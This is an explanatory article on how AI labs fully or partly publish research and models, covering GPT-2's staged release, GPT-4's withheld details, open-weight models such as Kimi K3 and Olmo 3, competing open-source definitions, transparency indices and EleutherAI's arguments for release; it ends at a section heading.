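# Open and Partial Publication of AI Research: The Case for Open Science and Its Limits

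## What an AI laboratory can publish or withhold

Open publication in artificial intelligence means releasing research in a form that lets other people check it, repeat it and build on it. Partial publication means releasing some of the results or materials while withholding others that an outsider would need to check or repeat the work. The distinction matters for large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and similar services, because making one produces many separate things: a paper, computer code, a body of training text, test results, and the model itself in many intermediate versions. A developer can release any of these and keep the rest, and people who disagree about whether AI research should be "open" often have different items in mind. Large companies such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI release some and withhold others. Non-profit groups responded by building models and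 releasing everything. The earliest of these groups was EleutherAI, which began in 2020 as an online chat group.

### How a developer makes a language model

A large language model consists of billions or trillions of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model text in small pieces called tokens, the model predicts the next token, and the program adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better.

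*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), an American non-profit, built a model with 32 billion weights, and includes a timetable. The team gathered web pages, academic PDFs and other text, removed duplicates and chose how much of each source to include. The main training run (pretraining) covered about 5.5 trillion tokens and took about 45 days, mostly on 1,024 processors. Two much shorter stages followed, one on text rich in mathematics, code and question answering, and the other on long documents so that the model could handle long inputs. The result of these stages is a base model, which continues text fluently but makes a poor assistant.

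Fine-tuning, further training that changes how an existing model behaves, took about nine more days. The team trained the model on sample answers, then on pairs of better and worse answers, and finally by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and the training program rewards successful attempts. At $2 per processor-hour, the whole 56 days would cost $2.75 million. That figure covers one run of the finished method and excludes most of the research needed to develop it. Throughout the process, the software saved copies of the weights, called checkpoints. The last checkpoint is the model that people use.

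### What each artefact lets an outsider do

An outsider might want to check a claim, repeat the work, look inside the model or alter it, and no single artefact serves all four purposes.

If a laboratory publishes only a paper, readers can judge the reasoning and another well-funded group can try the method, but both have to take the measurements on trust. Papers also differ in how much they disclose. *The Model Openness Framework* (White, Osborne and colleagues, 2024), a scheme for grading AI releases, distinguishes the technical report, which explains how a model performs and how to use it, from the research paper, which sets out the method in detail. It criticizes many developers' reports for including little about where the training data came from or how fine-tuning worked.

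Test results let outsiders compare models. Outsiders can also check the scores if they have the test questions, the scoring code and a way to run the model. Even a reproducible score may mislead, though, if the training text included the test questions. Ettinger and colleagues point to reinforcement learning experiments in which spurious rewards improved a model as much as correct ones did, which can happen when test questions leak into the training text. Outsiders can't rule out such a leak without seeing the data.

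Code lets an outsider rerun the procedure on different text and find steps missing from the paper, but without the original data they can produce a similar model at best. Developers can separately release the code for cleaning data, training the model, running it, and scoring it. Ai2 treats its training software as a separate product and announced a third version, Olmo-core 3, in October 2026.

According to White and colleagues, developers withhold training data more often than any other component. Outsiders who have the data can search it for test questions, private information, and bias, and can trace a model's output to text that may have shaped it. For Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues released the exact mixture of text used to train the model, a larger pool of 9 trillion cleaned pretraining tokens, and a sample of 150 billion tokens for people with less computing power. Repeating a training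 run requires the data, the code, and money for processors, and even then the second model may not match the first.

Checkpoints let an outsider study how a model changes as it learns, which the final weights alone cannot show. *Left-right asymmetry in predicting brain activity from LLMs' representations* (2026) follows OLMo 2, an earlier Ai2 model, through ten checkpoints, from 1 billion to about 4 trillion training tokens. The researchers chose it because they knew of no better model under 10 billion weights with enough checkpoints, and they used EleutherAI's Pythia models to make sure that the result did not depend on OLMo 2.

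Publishing the final weights expands what outsiders can do more than publishing any other artefact. Anyone who holds them can run the model without the developer's knowledge, examine its internal workings, and fine-tune it, including to remove its safeguards. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, note that some research on a model's internals needs direct access to the weights, which interfaces do not supply. They also stress that releasing weights is irreversible, because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. In practice, not everyone can run the largest models. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at 1.56 terabytes, and Moonshot AI's launch post, *Kimi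 K3* (2026), recommends running the model on 64 or more specialised processors.

Developers can also withhold the weights and sell access through an interface. Customers can check many claims about a model's behaviour by sending questions and recording the answers, and some interfaces let them fine-tune the model without receiving its weights. But customers are testing the whole service, including any filters and substitutions. When Moonshot AI ran Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on one set of programming tasks, 35% of the tasks hit "fallbacks", apparently cases where the service handed the work to something other than the model under test. Moonshot acknowledges in the notes to its *Kimi K3* model card that this may have lowered Fable 5's score. Interfaces can also leak information about the models behind them. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) reports that researchers used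 EleutherAI's testing software to work out the sizes of the GPT-3 models behind OpenAI's interface.

### Solaiman's release gradient

Irene Solaiman, a researcher at Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared models and datasets, arranged the ways of releasing a system into six levels, running from closed to open:

- Fully closed: nobody outside the developer can use the system. DeepMind's language model Gopher is an example.
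- Staged release: the developer releases the system in steps and looks for harm in between. OpenAI did this with GPT-2 in 2019, in four sizes over nine months.
- Hosted access: the public uses the model through a website or an app, as with ChatGPT.
- Access through a programming interface (API): customers connect their own software to the model. OpenAI first offered GPT-3 this way and allowed queries only.
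- Downloadable: outsiders get the weights, but the developer withholds other components, such as the training data.
- Fully open: outsiders get every component. Solaiman's examples include EleutherAI's GPT-J and GPT-Neo.

As systems move towards the open end of the scale, outside audits and research get easier, but misuse gets harder to control. Staged release fits the scale awkwardly because it describes a timetable, while the other levels describe how open a system is. Developers may also be unable to keep to the timetable. Stability AI began a staged release of its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in 2022, and the weights leaked 12 days after the hosted launch.

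Developers can also vet users at several of these levels. Vetting works fairly well for a hosted model, because the developer can revoke access, but less well for downloads, because an approved researcher can pass the file to a colleague. Structured access, in which chosen outsiders study a model under controls without receiving the weights, is a form of hosted access.

### Open weights, open source and open science

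An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download, whether or not its developer releases anything else. Tse and colleagues observe that most of the leading models that people loosely call "open source" are only open-weight, because their developers release neither the training data nor the full training process.

The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source software, set a stricter test in version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition. Everyone must be free to use, study, modify and share the system for any purpose without asking permission. The developer must release the weights and the complete code for preparing data, training the model and running it. The developer must also release "data information", a description of the training data detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

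Kimi K3's licence alone would disqualify it as open source. A company that sells access to models and has group revenue above $20 million over twelve months must reach a separate agreement with Moonshot before any commercial use. Willison gives Moonshot credit for using the term "open weight" and never "open source".

White and colleagues define open science as making every stage of the scientific process accessible so that others can replicate the work. Their framework separates completeness (how many of 17 components a developer releases) from openness (whether the licences permit free use). Class III, "Open Model", requires the model's architecture, its final weights, a report, test results and short summaries of the model and its data. Class II adds the code for training, running and testing the model. Only Class I, "Open Science", requires the training datasets, the code that processed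 them, intermediate checkpoints and a full research paper.

The three schemes disagree about training data. Solaiman's fully open level includes it. White and colleagues require it only for their top class, Class I, and accept data under any licence or none. The Open Source Initiative lets a developer withhold data it cannot lawfully share and describe it instead. A hospital that trained a model on patient records could therefore meet the initiative's definition but not qualify for Class I. Conversely, a company that released its weights and documentation under open licences but withheld its training code could earn a Class III badge but not meet the initiative's definition.

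In *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0*, a set of answers to common questions, the Open Source Initiative defends its decision not to require the release of all training data. Privacy law protects medical records, copyright law may allow training on a text but not redistributing it, and the public domain differs from country to country. The initiative therefore argues that requiring all the data would confine open source AI to a tiny niche. It adds that training data is not equivalent to source code, because volunteers who examined existing systems during the drafting judged the code for training and data processing more important than the data for modifying a model. Critics reply that releasing anything less than the full data compromises reproducibility, transparency and security.

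Much of this dispute arises because one side wants to be able to change a model and the other wants to be able to check it. The initiative took its central question from software, where it was what a programmer needs in order to change a program. Weights and code provide most of what is needed to change a model, but not to check one. Even from a thorough description of the data, an outsider cannot determine whether the data included a particular test question. The critics seem right on that point, but the hospital's problem remains, and White and colleagues offer no real solution beyond asking developers to document the limits on sharing.

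There is also disagreement about whether a model is open if its licence restricts how people may use it. Solaiman classes BLOOM, a multilingual model built by more than 1,000 volunteer researchers under the name BigScience, as fully open. White and colleagues do not consider it open because its licence prohibits some uses. The Open Source Initiative says BLOOM would probably meet its standard if the terms were different.

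All of these labels describe finished products, but Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022) use "science in the open" in *EleutherAI* to mean a research process that outsiders can watch and join while it is under way. EleutherAI's members plan projects, argue and report failed experiments on a public chat server with no formal membership. BigScience, by contrast, coordinated its work in an invitation-only workspace but still released its model, so a group can publish its results without opening its process. Working in the open lets other groups take an idea from the chat and publish it first. It also makes dangerous information harder to catch, because nobody can vet a running conversation as carefully as a group vets a model before release.

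### Six models compared

The table shows what the developers of six models made public at release. Claude Fable 5 represents the closed models of 2026, and gpt-oss is OpenAI's open-weight family.

| Artefact | GPT-3 (2020) | Claude Fable 5 (2026) | gpt-oss (2025) | Kimi K3 (2026) | Pythia (2023) | Olmo 3 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper or report | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
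| Test results | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Training code | No | No | No | In part | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Intermediate checkpoints | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Final weights | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Paid access from the developer | Yes, queries only | Yes | No | Yes | No | No, free demo |

The Olmo 3 column follows Ettinger and colleagues' inventory. For Pythia, EleutherAI lists the checkpoints and the order of the training data, and Pythia was among the models that passed when the Open Source Initiative's volunteers tested the new definition. The GPT-3 column fits Solaiman's account of API access, which extends only to the model. The columns for Claude Fable 5 and gpt-oss are less certain. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* supports the entries on final weights, and Moonshot's benchmark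 notes cite results that Anthropic published, but several of the remaining entries are based on the two companies' usual practice.

The partial release of Kimi K3 includes software for running the model efficiently, for communication between processors and for operating AI agents at scale, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Neurohive's *Kimi K3 Review* adds that Moonshot described how it collected its training data but did not release the datasets. K3 is far more open than Claude Fable 5 for anyone who wants to run a model privately or alter it, but the two are about equally closed for anyone who wants to know whether the model was trained on its test questions.

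## What Google, Microsoft and OpenAI publish, and what they stopped publishing

When OpenAI began as a non-profit in 2015, its founders promised to encourage researchers to publish their papers and code and to share any patents with the world, according to Tech Policy Press' *In the Name of Openness*. In 2023, the company launched GPT-4 with a report that did not give the model's size. OpenAI had previously withheld a model, but now it was also withholding a model's description, and Google did the same within weeks.

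### GPT-2: a staged release

When OpenAI finished GPT-2, sharing trained models was routine and expected, according to *Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's study drawing on 42 interviews with AI researchers. Google had released its language model BERT only months earlier.

OpenAI broke with the practice on 14 February 2019. With *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it published a technical paper, code for generating text, and a small version of its language model with 124 million weights. It withheld the full model of 1.5 billion weights, the training code, and the dataset of 8 million web pages.

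OpenAI said it withheld the model because it feared that people might use it to generate deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale, including fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. The company called the decision an experiment and wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". It acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped that withholding it would limit the number of organisations that could initially release such a model and give everyone else time to discuss the consequences.

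In May OpenAI turned this one-off decision into a staged release. It published a version with 355 million weights and gave selected partners the two larger versions. When choosing what to release, it considered how easily people could get coherent text from each size, how soon others would replicate the work, and any evidence of misuse.

OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version in August. Its *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* reports that more than five groups had told the company they had replicated GPT-2. It also includes early results from the partners. In a Cornell University study, 72% of one group of readers judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles, although a person had picked the better GPT-2 samples. Software for detecting machine-written text reached accuracies in the low to mid 90s, but OpenAI thought a working detector would need at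 least 99.9%.

OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model in November. Cornell's readers had given its text a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the version already public and 6.07 for the one before that. OpenAI wrote in *GPT-2 1.5B release* that this small increase made it more inclined to publish. Another partner, a terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute, had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda, but OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". After the release, outsiders had all the weights but only a sample of the training text.

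### The argument over GPT-2

Hugh Zhang (2019), in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*, distinguished destructive technologies, such as nuclear weapons, from deceptive ones, such as photo editing. He argued that society has to restrict access to destructive technologies. A deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it, so Zhang thought the better defence was to make its abilities as public as possible. His main example was Photoshop. Almost anyone can use it to fake a photograph, and partly for that reason few people trust a surprising photograph. He also argued that researchers make fast progress by building on each other's code and need to be able to replicate extraordinary claims. If OpenAI still thought a delay was necessary, he wanted it to commit to a release date.

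The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, mostly criticised how OpenAI had made the decision. OpenAI had let a few journalists use the full model before the announcement while refusing access to academics, and it had listed risks without rigorously assessing them. The EFF also objected to the phrase "responsible disclosure", which OpenAI had borrowed from computer security, where a researcher keeps a flaw secret from the public until the software's maker has fixed it and then publishes the details. Nobody could issue a fix for convincing fake text, and OpenAI had set no date for publication.

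Eric Zelikman (2019), in *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model*, replied that the Photoshop comparison fails because people mostly inform each other in words, and images usually only support the text. His main worry was astroturfing, the faking of popular support. Doing this by hand takes time and money, and crude automation can be detected because it repeats the same phrases. With GPT-2, one person could post any number of varied comments. Zelikman accepted that a copy of the model would probably appear within months, but he still thought the delay worthwhile because it gave lawmakers some opportunity to respond and researchers practice on a low-stakes case. He would have let non-profit institutions use the model under contract for defined research.

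In *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the teaching and research group fast.ai, tried to estimate how much protection the delay provided. He started from OpenAI's previous model, which had needed 8 processors for a month. GPT-2 had about ten times as many weights, so he assumed 80 processors, or roughly $50,000 of rented computing, and doubled that to $100,000 to allow for trial and error. A government planning to disrupt an election could easily afford this, but many of the people who might build defences could not. But even a couple of months' warning was useful, and Howard did not reach a verdict.

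Events supported parts of both cases. Other groups quickly replicated the model, as everyone had predicted. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, an independent researcher named Connor Leahy announced that he had replicated it and would publish his version in defiance of OpenAI. He later changed his mind, and in 2020 he helped found EleutherAI. OpenAI published the full model after nine months, close to the time-limited delay that Zhang had been willing to accept, so the two sides did not disagree much about GPT-2 itself. The critics' broader fear that other laboratories would come to see withholding as normal has proved largely correct, although later decisions had commercial motives that OpenAI did not cite in 2019.

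### GPT-3: a detailed paper and paid access

OpenAI's *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (May 2020) describes GPT-3 in detail. It lists eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion weights, with the number of layers, batch size and learning rate for each. It also gives the mix of training text: 60% filtered web pages from the Common Crawl archive, 22% pages that Reddit users had linked to, 16% from two collections of books, and 3% Wikipedia (the figures are rounded). The researchers also disclosed that a bug had left some test questions in the training text. Retraining the model would have cost too much, so they estimated the effect and marked the doubtful scores.

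OpenAI withheld GPT-3's weights and training datasets. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the GPT-3 paper, lists the proportion of training data drawn from each source but describes the book collections only as "internet-based books corpora", so a reader could copy the proportions without knowing which books to use.

In June 2020 OpenAI began selling access to GPT-3 through an API. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not open-sourcing the model. Revenue from the API would pay for research and safety work. A hosted service would give smaller businesses access to models that few organisations could run themselves. OpenAI could also cut off customers who caused harm. It had already raised concerns about misuse with GPT-2, but the argument about revenue was new. OpenAI reviewed each product built on the API before it went live. Tens of thousands of researchers applied for an academic access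 programme, which at first admitted very few.

In September Microsoft (2020) announced that it would "exclusively license" GPT-3. *OpenAI licenses GPT-3 technology to Microsoft* (2020) left out the word "exclusively" and assured customers that they would keep their access. Most likely, only Microsoft could build the underlying model into its products, while everyone else could only send text to OpenAI's service and get text back. Microsoft presented the deal as a way to democratise AI. By then EleutherAI's founders had set out to build a public equivalent of GPT-3.

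### Microsoft and Google from 2020 to 2022

Microsoft had already limited access to a large model of its own, Turing-NLG, which it announced in February 2020. At 17 billion weights, it was the largest language model anyone had described publicly. Microsoft published a blog post with test results and offered a private demonstration to a small group of academics, for what it called initial testing and feedback. It also released DeepSpeed, the software that made training at that scale practical, so other laboratories could adopt Microsoft's engineering but could not examine the model.

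Google followed a similar course. In January 2020 it described a chatbot called Meena but decided against a public demonstration because of unsolved problems with safety and bias. DeepMind, Google's London-based sister company, published a paper on a larger model, Gopher, in 2021, and Google published papers on two more, LaMDA and PaLM, in 2022. The papers were detailed, but neither company released the models' weights. The paper on PaLM, which had 540 billion weights, described the architecture, the hardware and the mixture of training text. DeepMind's 2022 paper on Chinchilla changed how the industry balanced model size against training data, although outsiders could not download the model. Google also continued to release smaller models, such as the T5 family.

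In those years, "closed" usually meant that a company published its method but withheld the model. Meta went further in 2022 and released OPT-175B, which Tech Policy Press describes as an open alternative to GPT-3.

In late 2020 Reuters reported that Google had introduced an extra review for studies on "sensitive topics". By early 2021 Google had forced out two prominent researchers, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. Executives told staff that they were testing a questionnaire to assess projects for risk and that most papers would need no extra vetting, according to a Reuters story that ARY News republished as *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*.

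### GPT-4: a report without the method

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes GPT-4 as a transformer, the standard design for language models, trained on public and licensed data and then fine-tuned using human feedback. OpenAI withheld all other details of the design, including the number of weights, as well as the hardware, the amount of computing, the training method and how it assembled the dataset. It gave two reasons, "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models", but did not say which reason applied to which details. The company planned to share more technical details with additional third parties, who would advise it on how to weigh competition and safety against the scientific value of transparency.

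OpenAI did publish exam and benchmark scores, software for testing models, and a long system card. It also published what looks like a scientific finding. The team had predicted GPT-4's final loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, shortly after training began. To do this they trained much smaller models with the same method and fitted the curve

$$L(C) = aC^b + c$$

Here $C$ is the computing power used in training, $L(C)$ is the loss, and $c$ is the part of the loss that no amount of computing power removes. The team estimated $a$, $b$ and $c$ from models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computing power, then extended the curve to predict GPT-4's loss very accurately.

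The "GPT-4 Technical Report" states that OpenAI predicted GPT-4's final loss from much smaller models, but outsiders can't check this. OpenAI measured the loss on its own private code, and it rescaled the horizontal axis of the published graph so that GPT-4's training compute equals 1, which hides the real amount. Readers still learn that prediction across such a range is possible, which is useful.

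Readers also have to take OpenAI's word for the benchmark scores. The company disclosed that parts of BIG-bench, a public collection of tests, had accidentally entered the training text, and it discarded the affected results. This was candid, but readers depended on the company to tell them about the problem.

Google did the same about two months later. It had described PaLM in detail in 2022, but its report on the successor, PaLM 2, left out the model's exact size and architecture.

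### AlphaFold 3: the same pattern in biology

In 2021, DeepMind released the code and weights of AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and biologists around the world adopted it. Its successor, AlphaFold 3, can also predict how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, including many drugs. Google had merged DeepMind with its own AI research group by the time *Nature* published the AlphaFold 3 paper in May 2024. With the paper, the company released an outline of the algorithm in pseudocode and a free website that ran a limited number of predictions a day for non-commercial users. It withheld the code and weights, and the website did not let users test their own drug candidates. DeepMind said it had to balance access for scientists against the interests of its sister company, Isomorphic Labs, which uses the system to develop drugs.

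*Nature* normally expects authors to make their code available, but it published the AlphaFold 3 paper without the code. More than 1,000 scientists signed an open letter arguing that the journal had waived its own rules and that nobody could test or build on the paper's claims without the code. One of them, Roland Dunbrack, had reviewed the paper for *Nature* and had asked for the code but didn't receive it. The journal's editors defended the decision in an editorial, saying its policy allows exceptions.

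DeepMind promised within days to release the model for academic use inside six months, and it did so that November. Anyone could then download the code, but academics had to apply for the weights, and the terms ruled out commercial use. The protest seems to have worked at least partly because DeepMind had published through a journal with written rules that critics could cite. OpenAI published the GPT-4 report itself, without needing an editor's approval.

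Google has since moved people away from this work. In July 2026, the Financial Times reported that Google had reassigned most of the original AlphaFold authors in the previous year, according to PYMNTS's *Google Reshuffles Nobel-Winning DeepMind AI Team*.

### Stricter review at Google DeepMind

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) attributes the report to seven current and former DeepMind scientists. Under the new rules, the company holds back "strategic" papers on generative AI for six months, and researchers often have to convince several colleagues that a paper deserves publication. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that scientists could publish papers that gave away secrets about Gemini, Google's main family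 of models, only after a delay or not at all.

Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) quotes one researcher who told the newspaper, "I cannot imagine us putting out the transformer papers for general use now." Google researchers introduced the transformer in 2017, and OpenAI built every GPT model on it. The remark suggests that the company sees publishing that work as a mistake and does not intend to repeat it.

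The many outlets that covered the story all relied on the Financial Times, so the evidence is one newspaper's interviews with unnamed people. The claims are specific and fit what Google had already done with PaLM 2, but they describe delayed and selective publication, not a ban. The purpose of the restrictions had also changed since 2020, when the "sensitive topics" review dealt with subjects that might cause controversy. The newer rules protect commercially valuable methods.

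Meta, long the most prominent American defender of open models, qualified its position in July 2025, when its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company would have to be careful about what it open sourced as AI approached superintelligence. His statement was about models and left Meta's policy on papers unclear.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Individual cases can mislead, because a company may withhold one model and document the next one well. Researchers at Stanford University and other institutions have tried to measure disclosure more systematically with the Foundation Model Transparency Index. They score each company's main model on 100 indicators and give a point for each item the company discloses. The indicators cover the resources that went into a model, its properties, and its distribution and use. One indicator in the early editions was whether a developer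 disclosed the wages it paid to people who label data.

| Edition | Companies scored | Source of information | Average score out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | Researchers searched public documents | 37 |
| May 2024 | 14 | Companies filed reports | 58 |
| December 2025 | 13 | Seven companies filed reports; researchers compiled the other six | 40 |

Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reported that Meta's Llama 2 scored highest in the first edition, with 54 points, and Amazon's Titan Text scored lowest, with 12. *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators. Part of that year's improvement probably came from the new procedure, because companies that filled in a report could disclose information they had never published before.

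Stanford University (2025) described the fall to 40 as a significant decline, but changes in the indicators and in the group of companies weaken the comparison. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the team updated the indicators to reflect changes in the industry, so a company that disclosed as much as before could still have lost points.

The rankings also changed, and they are less sensitive than averages to a change of questions. According to AlgeriaTech's *The Most Capable Models Are Now the Most Opaque*, among the six companies that appeared in all three editions, Meta fell from first in 2023 to last in 2025, and OpenAI fell from second to second-to-last. IBM scored 95 in 2025, so a commercial developer can evidently disclose nearly everything the index covers. But IBM does not compete with OpenAI for the most capable model, so it gives up less by explaining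 its methods.

The 2025 edition of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* assessed Google's Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3. Both companies earned no points for basic information about the model, including its size and architecture. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports that both were also among ten companies that disclosed none of the key information on energy use, carbon emissions or water. Microsoft took part in the 2024 edition but is missing from the 2025 one.

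The five developers of open-weight models outscored the eight closed developers overall and in every broad area. But Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, which all published weights, finished in the bottom half. The weights alone do not show where the training text came from or how much electricity training used.

### System cards and smaller open models

As companies publish fewer methods papers, the system card (Google calls it a "model card") has become the main document that accompanies a leading closed model. It covers what the developer tested, which risks it found and which safeguards it added. Companies decide how much to include, and in 2025 some published their cards late.

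Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a model card. On 2 April a spokesperson told Fortune that one was "forthcoming", but it still had not appeared a week later, according to Fortune's *Google Gemini 2.5 Pro missing model card* (2025). OpenAI had likewise published the card for its Deep Research tool weeks after launch. Google published a short card later in April. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'* (Nolan, 2025) reports that in August 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its safety pledges. The pledges were international commitments that Google had signed voluntarily, so the lawmakers had no law to enforce.

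The same companies now release smaller open-weight models alongside their closed ones, such as Google's Gemma family and Microsoft's Phi. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released a strong open-weight model, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that his company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open-sourcing its technology. OpenAI then announced in the spring of 2025 that it would publish its first open-weight language model since GPT-2, and it released gpt-oss that August.

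OpenAI also had a commercial motive. Naveen Rao, a vice-president at the software company Databricks, told Fortune (2025) that an open-weight model would help OpenAI reach customers who would not use its hosted service. A bank, for example, may not want its customers' data to leave its own computers. OpenAI ran risk tests on gpt-oss before release and published them, but it did not release the training data and code. Altman had changed his mind about openness only to the extent of releasing the weights of a second-tier model, without the kind of description that the GPT-3 paper had given.

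### Mathematics from unreleased models

In 2026 OpenAI began to publish mathematical results from models that nobody outside the company could use. In February it posted an internal model's attempts at First Proof, ten research problems that mathematicians had chosen as a test. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) acknowledges that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In May another unreleased model disproved a conjecture concerning Paul Erdős's 1946 problem about distances between points in a plane. Around the start of August, OpenAI published ten more results from an internal version of GPT-6 Astra, a model it released in September. Axios' *AI is changing math* (2026) notes that Anthropic and Google have also reported mathematical advances, including one from an unreleased research model.

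The largest release came on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an unreleased model. The same model was behind OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Many of the manuscripts came with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI warned that results without a Lean proof could contain errors.

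This kind of partial publication suits mathematics better than most research, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on who produced it and anyone with the Lean file can check it. Once a person has confirmed that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, readers don't need to trust OpenAI or have access to its model. They did need one or the other for GPT-4's exam scores, which were claims about the model itself.

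Readers may also draw conclusions about the model from the manuscripts, but they cannot verify those conclusions by checking the proofs. Willison (2026), a programmer who follows AI releases on his blog, raised the main difficulty in August. OpenAI claimed to have spent less than $2,000 on each of its ten solved problems, but it did not say on how many others it had spent the same amount without success. First Proof avoided this problem because outsiders had set all ten questions in advance, so readers could count the failures. The 722 manuscripts are a much larger collection, but nobody can calculate a success rate from them without knowing the number of attempts. Outsiders also cannot test how much human help the model needed or give it a problem of their own.

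## EleutherAI's case for open research

In the summer of 2020, most researchers could read OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 but could not use or inspect the model. EleutherAI set out to build a copy that anyone could download. Over the next two years, its members argued separately for releasing a large language model to the public and for doing their research in public. They attached conditions to the argument for release that matter more now than they did then.

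### From a chat server to GPT-NeoX-20B

EleutherAI began as "something of a joke", Connor Leahy told VentureBeat in early 2021. He had suggested on a chat server for machine learning enthusiasts that someone try to replicate GPT-3. He, Leo Gao and Sid Black opened their own server in July 2020. They called it LibreAI at first and soon renamed it after the Greek word for liberty. Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists and researchers from other fields, according to Phang and colleagues.

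OpenAI had not released GPT-3's training text, so the group assembled its own. Around New Year's Day 2021 it published the Pile, more than 800 gigabytes of text from 22 sources, including medical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code and film subtitles. It then trained two GPT-Neo models, with 1.3 and 2.7 billion weights. In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) recalls leaving them on its hard drives for months because it expected little interest in models so small. It released them on 21 March 2021, and people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times by July. GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, followed in June 2021, and GPT-NeoX-20B, with 20 billion, on 9 February 2022. Each was the largest English model of its type that anyone could download when it was released.

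EleutherAI originally planned a larger model. CoreWeave, a cloud computing company, lent the group processors in exchange for an open model that its customers could use, and VentureBeat reported that a model similar to GPT-3 might arrive as early as August 2021. A worldwide chip shortage delayed the work, and the model that EleutherAI eventually released, GPT-NeoX-20B, was about a ninth of GPT-3's size. *GPT-NeoX-20B* (Black, Biderman and colleagues, 2022) reports that the model scored 72% on a test that asks for the last word of a passage, compared with 75% for the largest GPT-3 model. On trivia questions, the scores were 26% and 41%. EleutherAI's best model was clearly weaker than one that OpenAI had finished almost two years earlier, and the group's argument for releasing its model relied on that fact.

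### Safety research that needs the weights

In a 2021 blog post, *Why Release a Large Language Model?*, EleutherAI concluded that building and releasing a model like GPT-3 would benefit society on balance, because more people could then do safety research on such models.

EleutherAI thought the first transformative AI, a system that changes society as much as the industrial revolution did, might be a scaled-up transformer with no fundamentally new idea. In that case, researchers could learn about dangerous future systems by studying weaker transformers now. Much of that work requires access to the model itself. Interpretability researchers, for example, try to trace how a model's weights produce its answers, which they cannot do through an interface that returns only text. Small models are a poor substitute because some abilities appear only at larger scales. The best-known example was GPT-3's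 ability to pick up a task from a few examples in the prompt.

Black and colleagues supported this by listing papers that earlier public models had made possible, including studies of how much training text a model memorises and of how to find and edit a single fact inside it. Partial publication also limited their own project. Several groups had reported that removing duplicate passages from the training text produces a better model. GPT-NeoX-20B was trained on text with duplicates and showed no sign of harm, but none of those groups had released the models behind their claims, so the team could not find out why the results differed. They also skipped part of their planned comparison with GPT-3 because they could not afford OpenAI's fees.

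Black and colleagues accepted that releasing the weights of GPT-NeoX-20B would also help people who want to build more powerful models, but they expected this risk to be small. The organisations pushing hardest for new capabilities already had stronger models, and by the team's count GPT-NeoX-20B was only the thirteenth largest dense language model (one that uses all its weights for every token). They therefore expected most of the benefit to go to people with less money and equipment. This reasoning seems right for GPT-NeoX-20B but would not apply to a model that led the field.

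A developer could also give access only to researchers, as Eric Zelikman had proposed for GPT-2. EleutherAI did not discuss this option in the 2021 post. Black and colleagues came closest to addressing it when they wrote that meaningful independent evaluation is impossible while a few companies control the models and restrict what outsiders may do with them. They had some grounds for this, since OpenAI's academic programme at first admitted very few of its applicants. But their complaint is about how companies ran their access schemes, and a scheme with an independent gatekeeper and access to the weights might have resolved most of it.

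Researchers also showed less interest in some of the material than EleutherAI had hoped. The group saved partially trained checkpoints of GPT-NeoX-20B and offered them to anyone who asked. In its second retrospective, in 2023, the group reported receiving "zero serious requests" for them. But two papers cited Pythia, a set of smaller models designed for studying how training works, within a week of its release. Researchers apparently wanted checkpoints that were easier to download and run than those of a 20-billion-parameter model.

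### The damage from the GPT-3 paper

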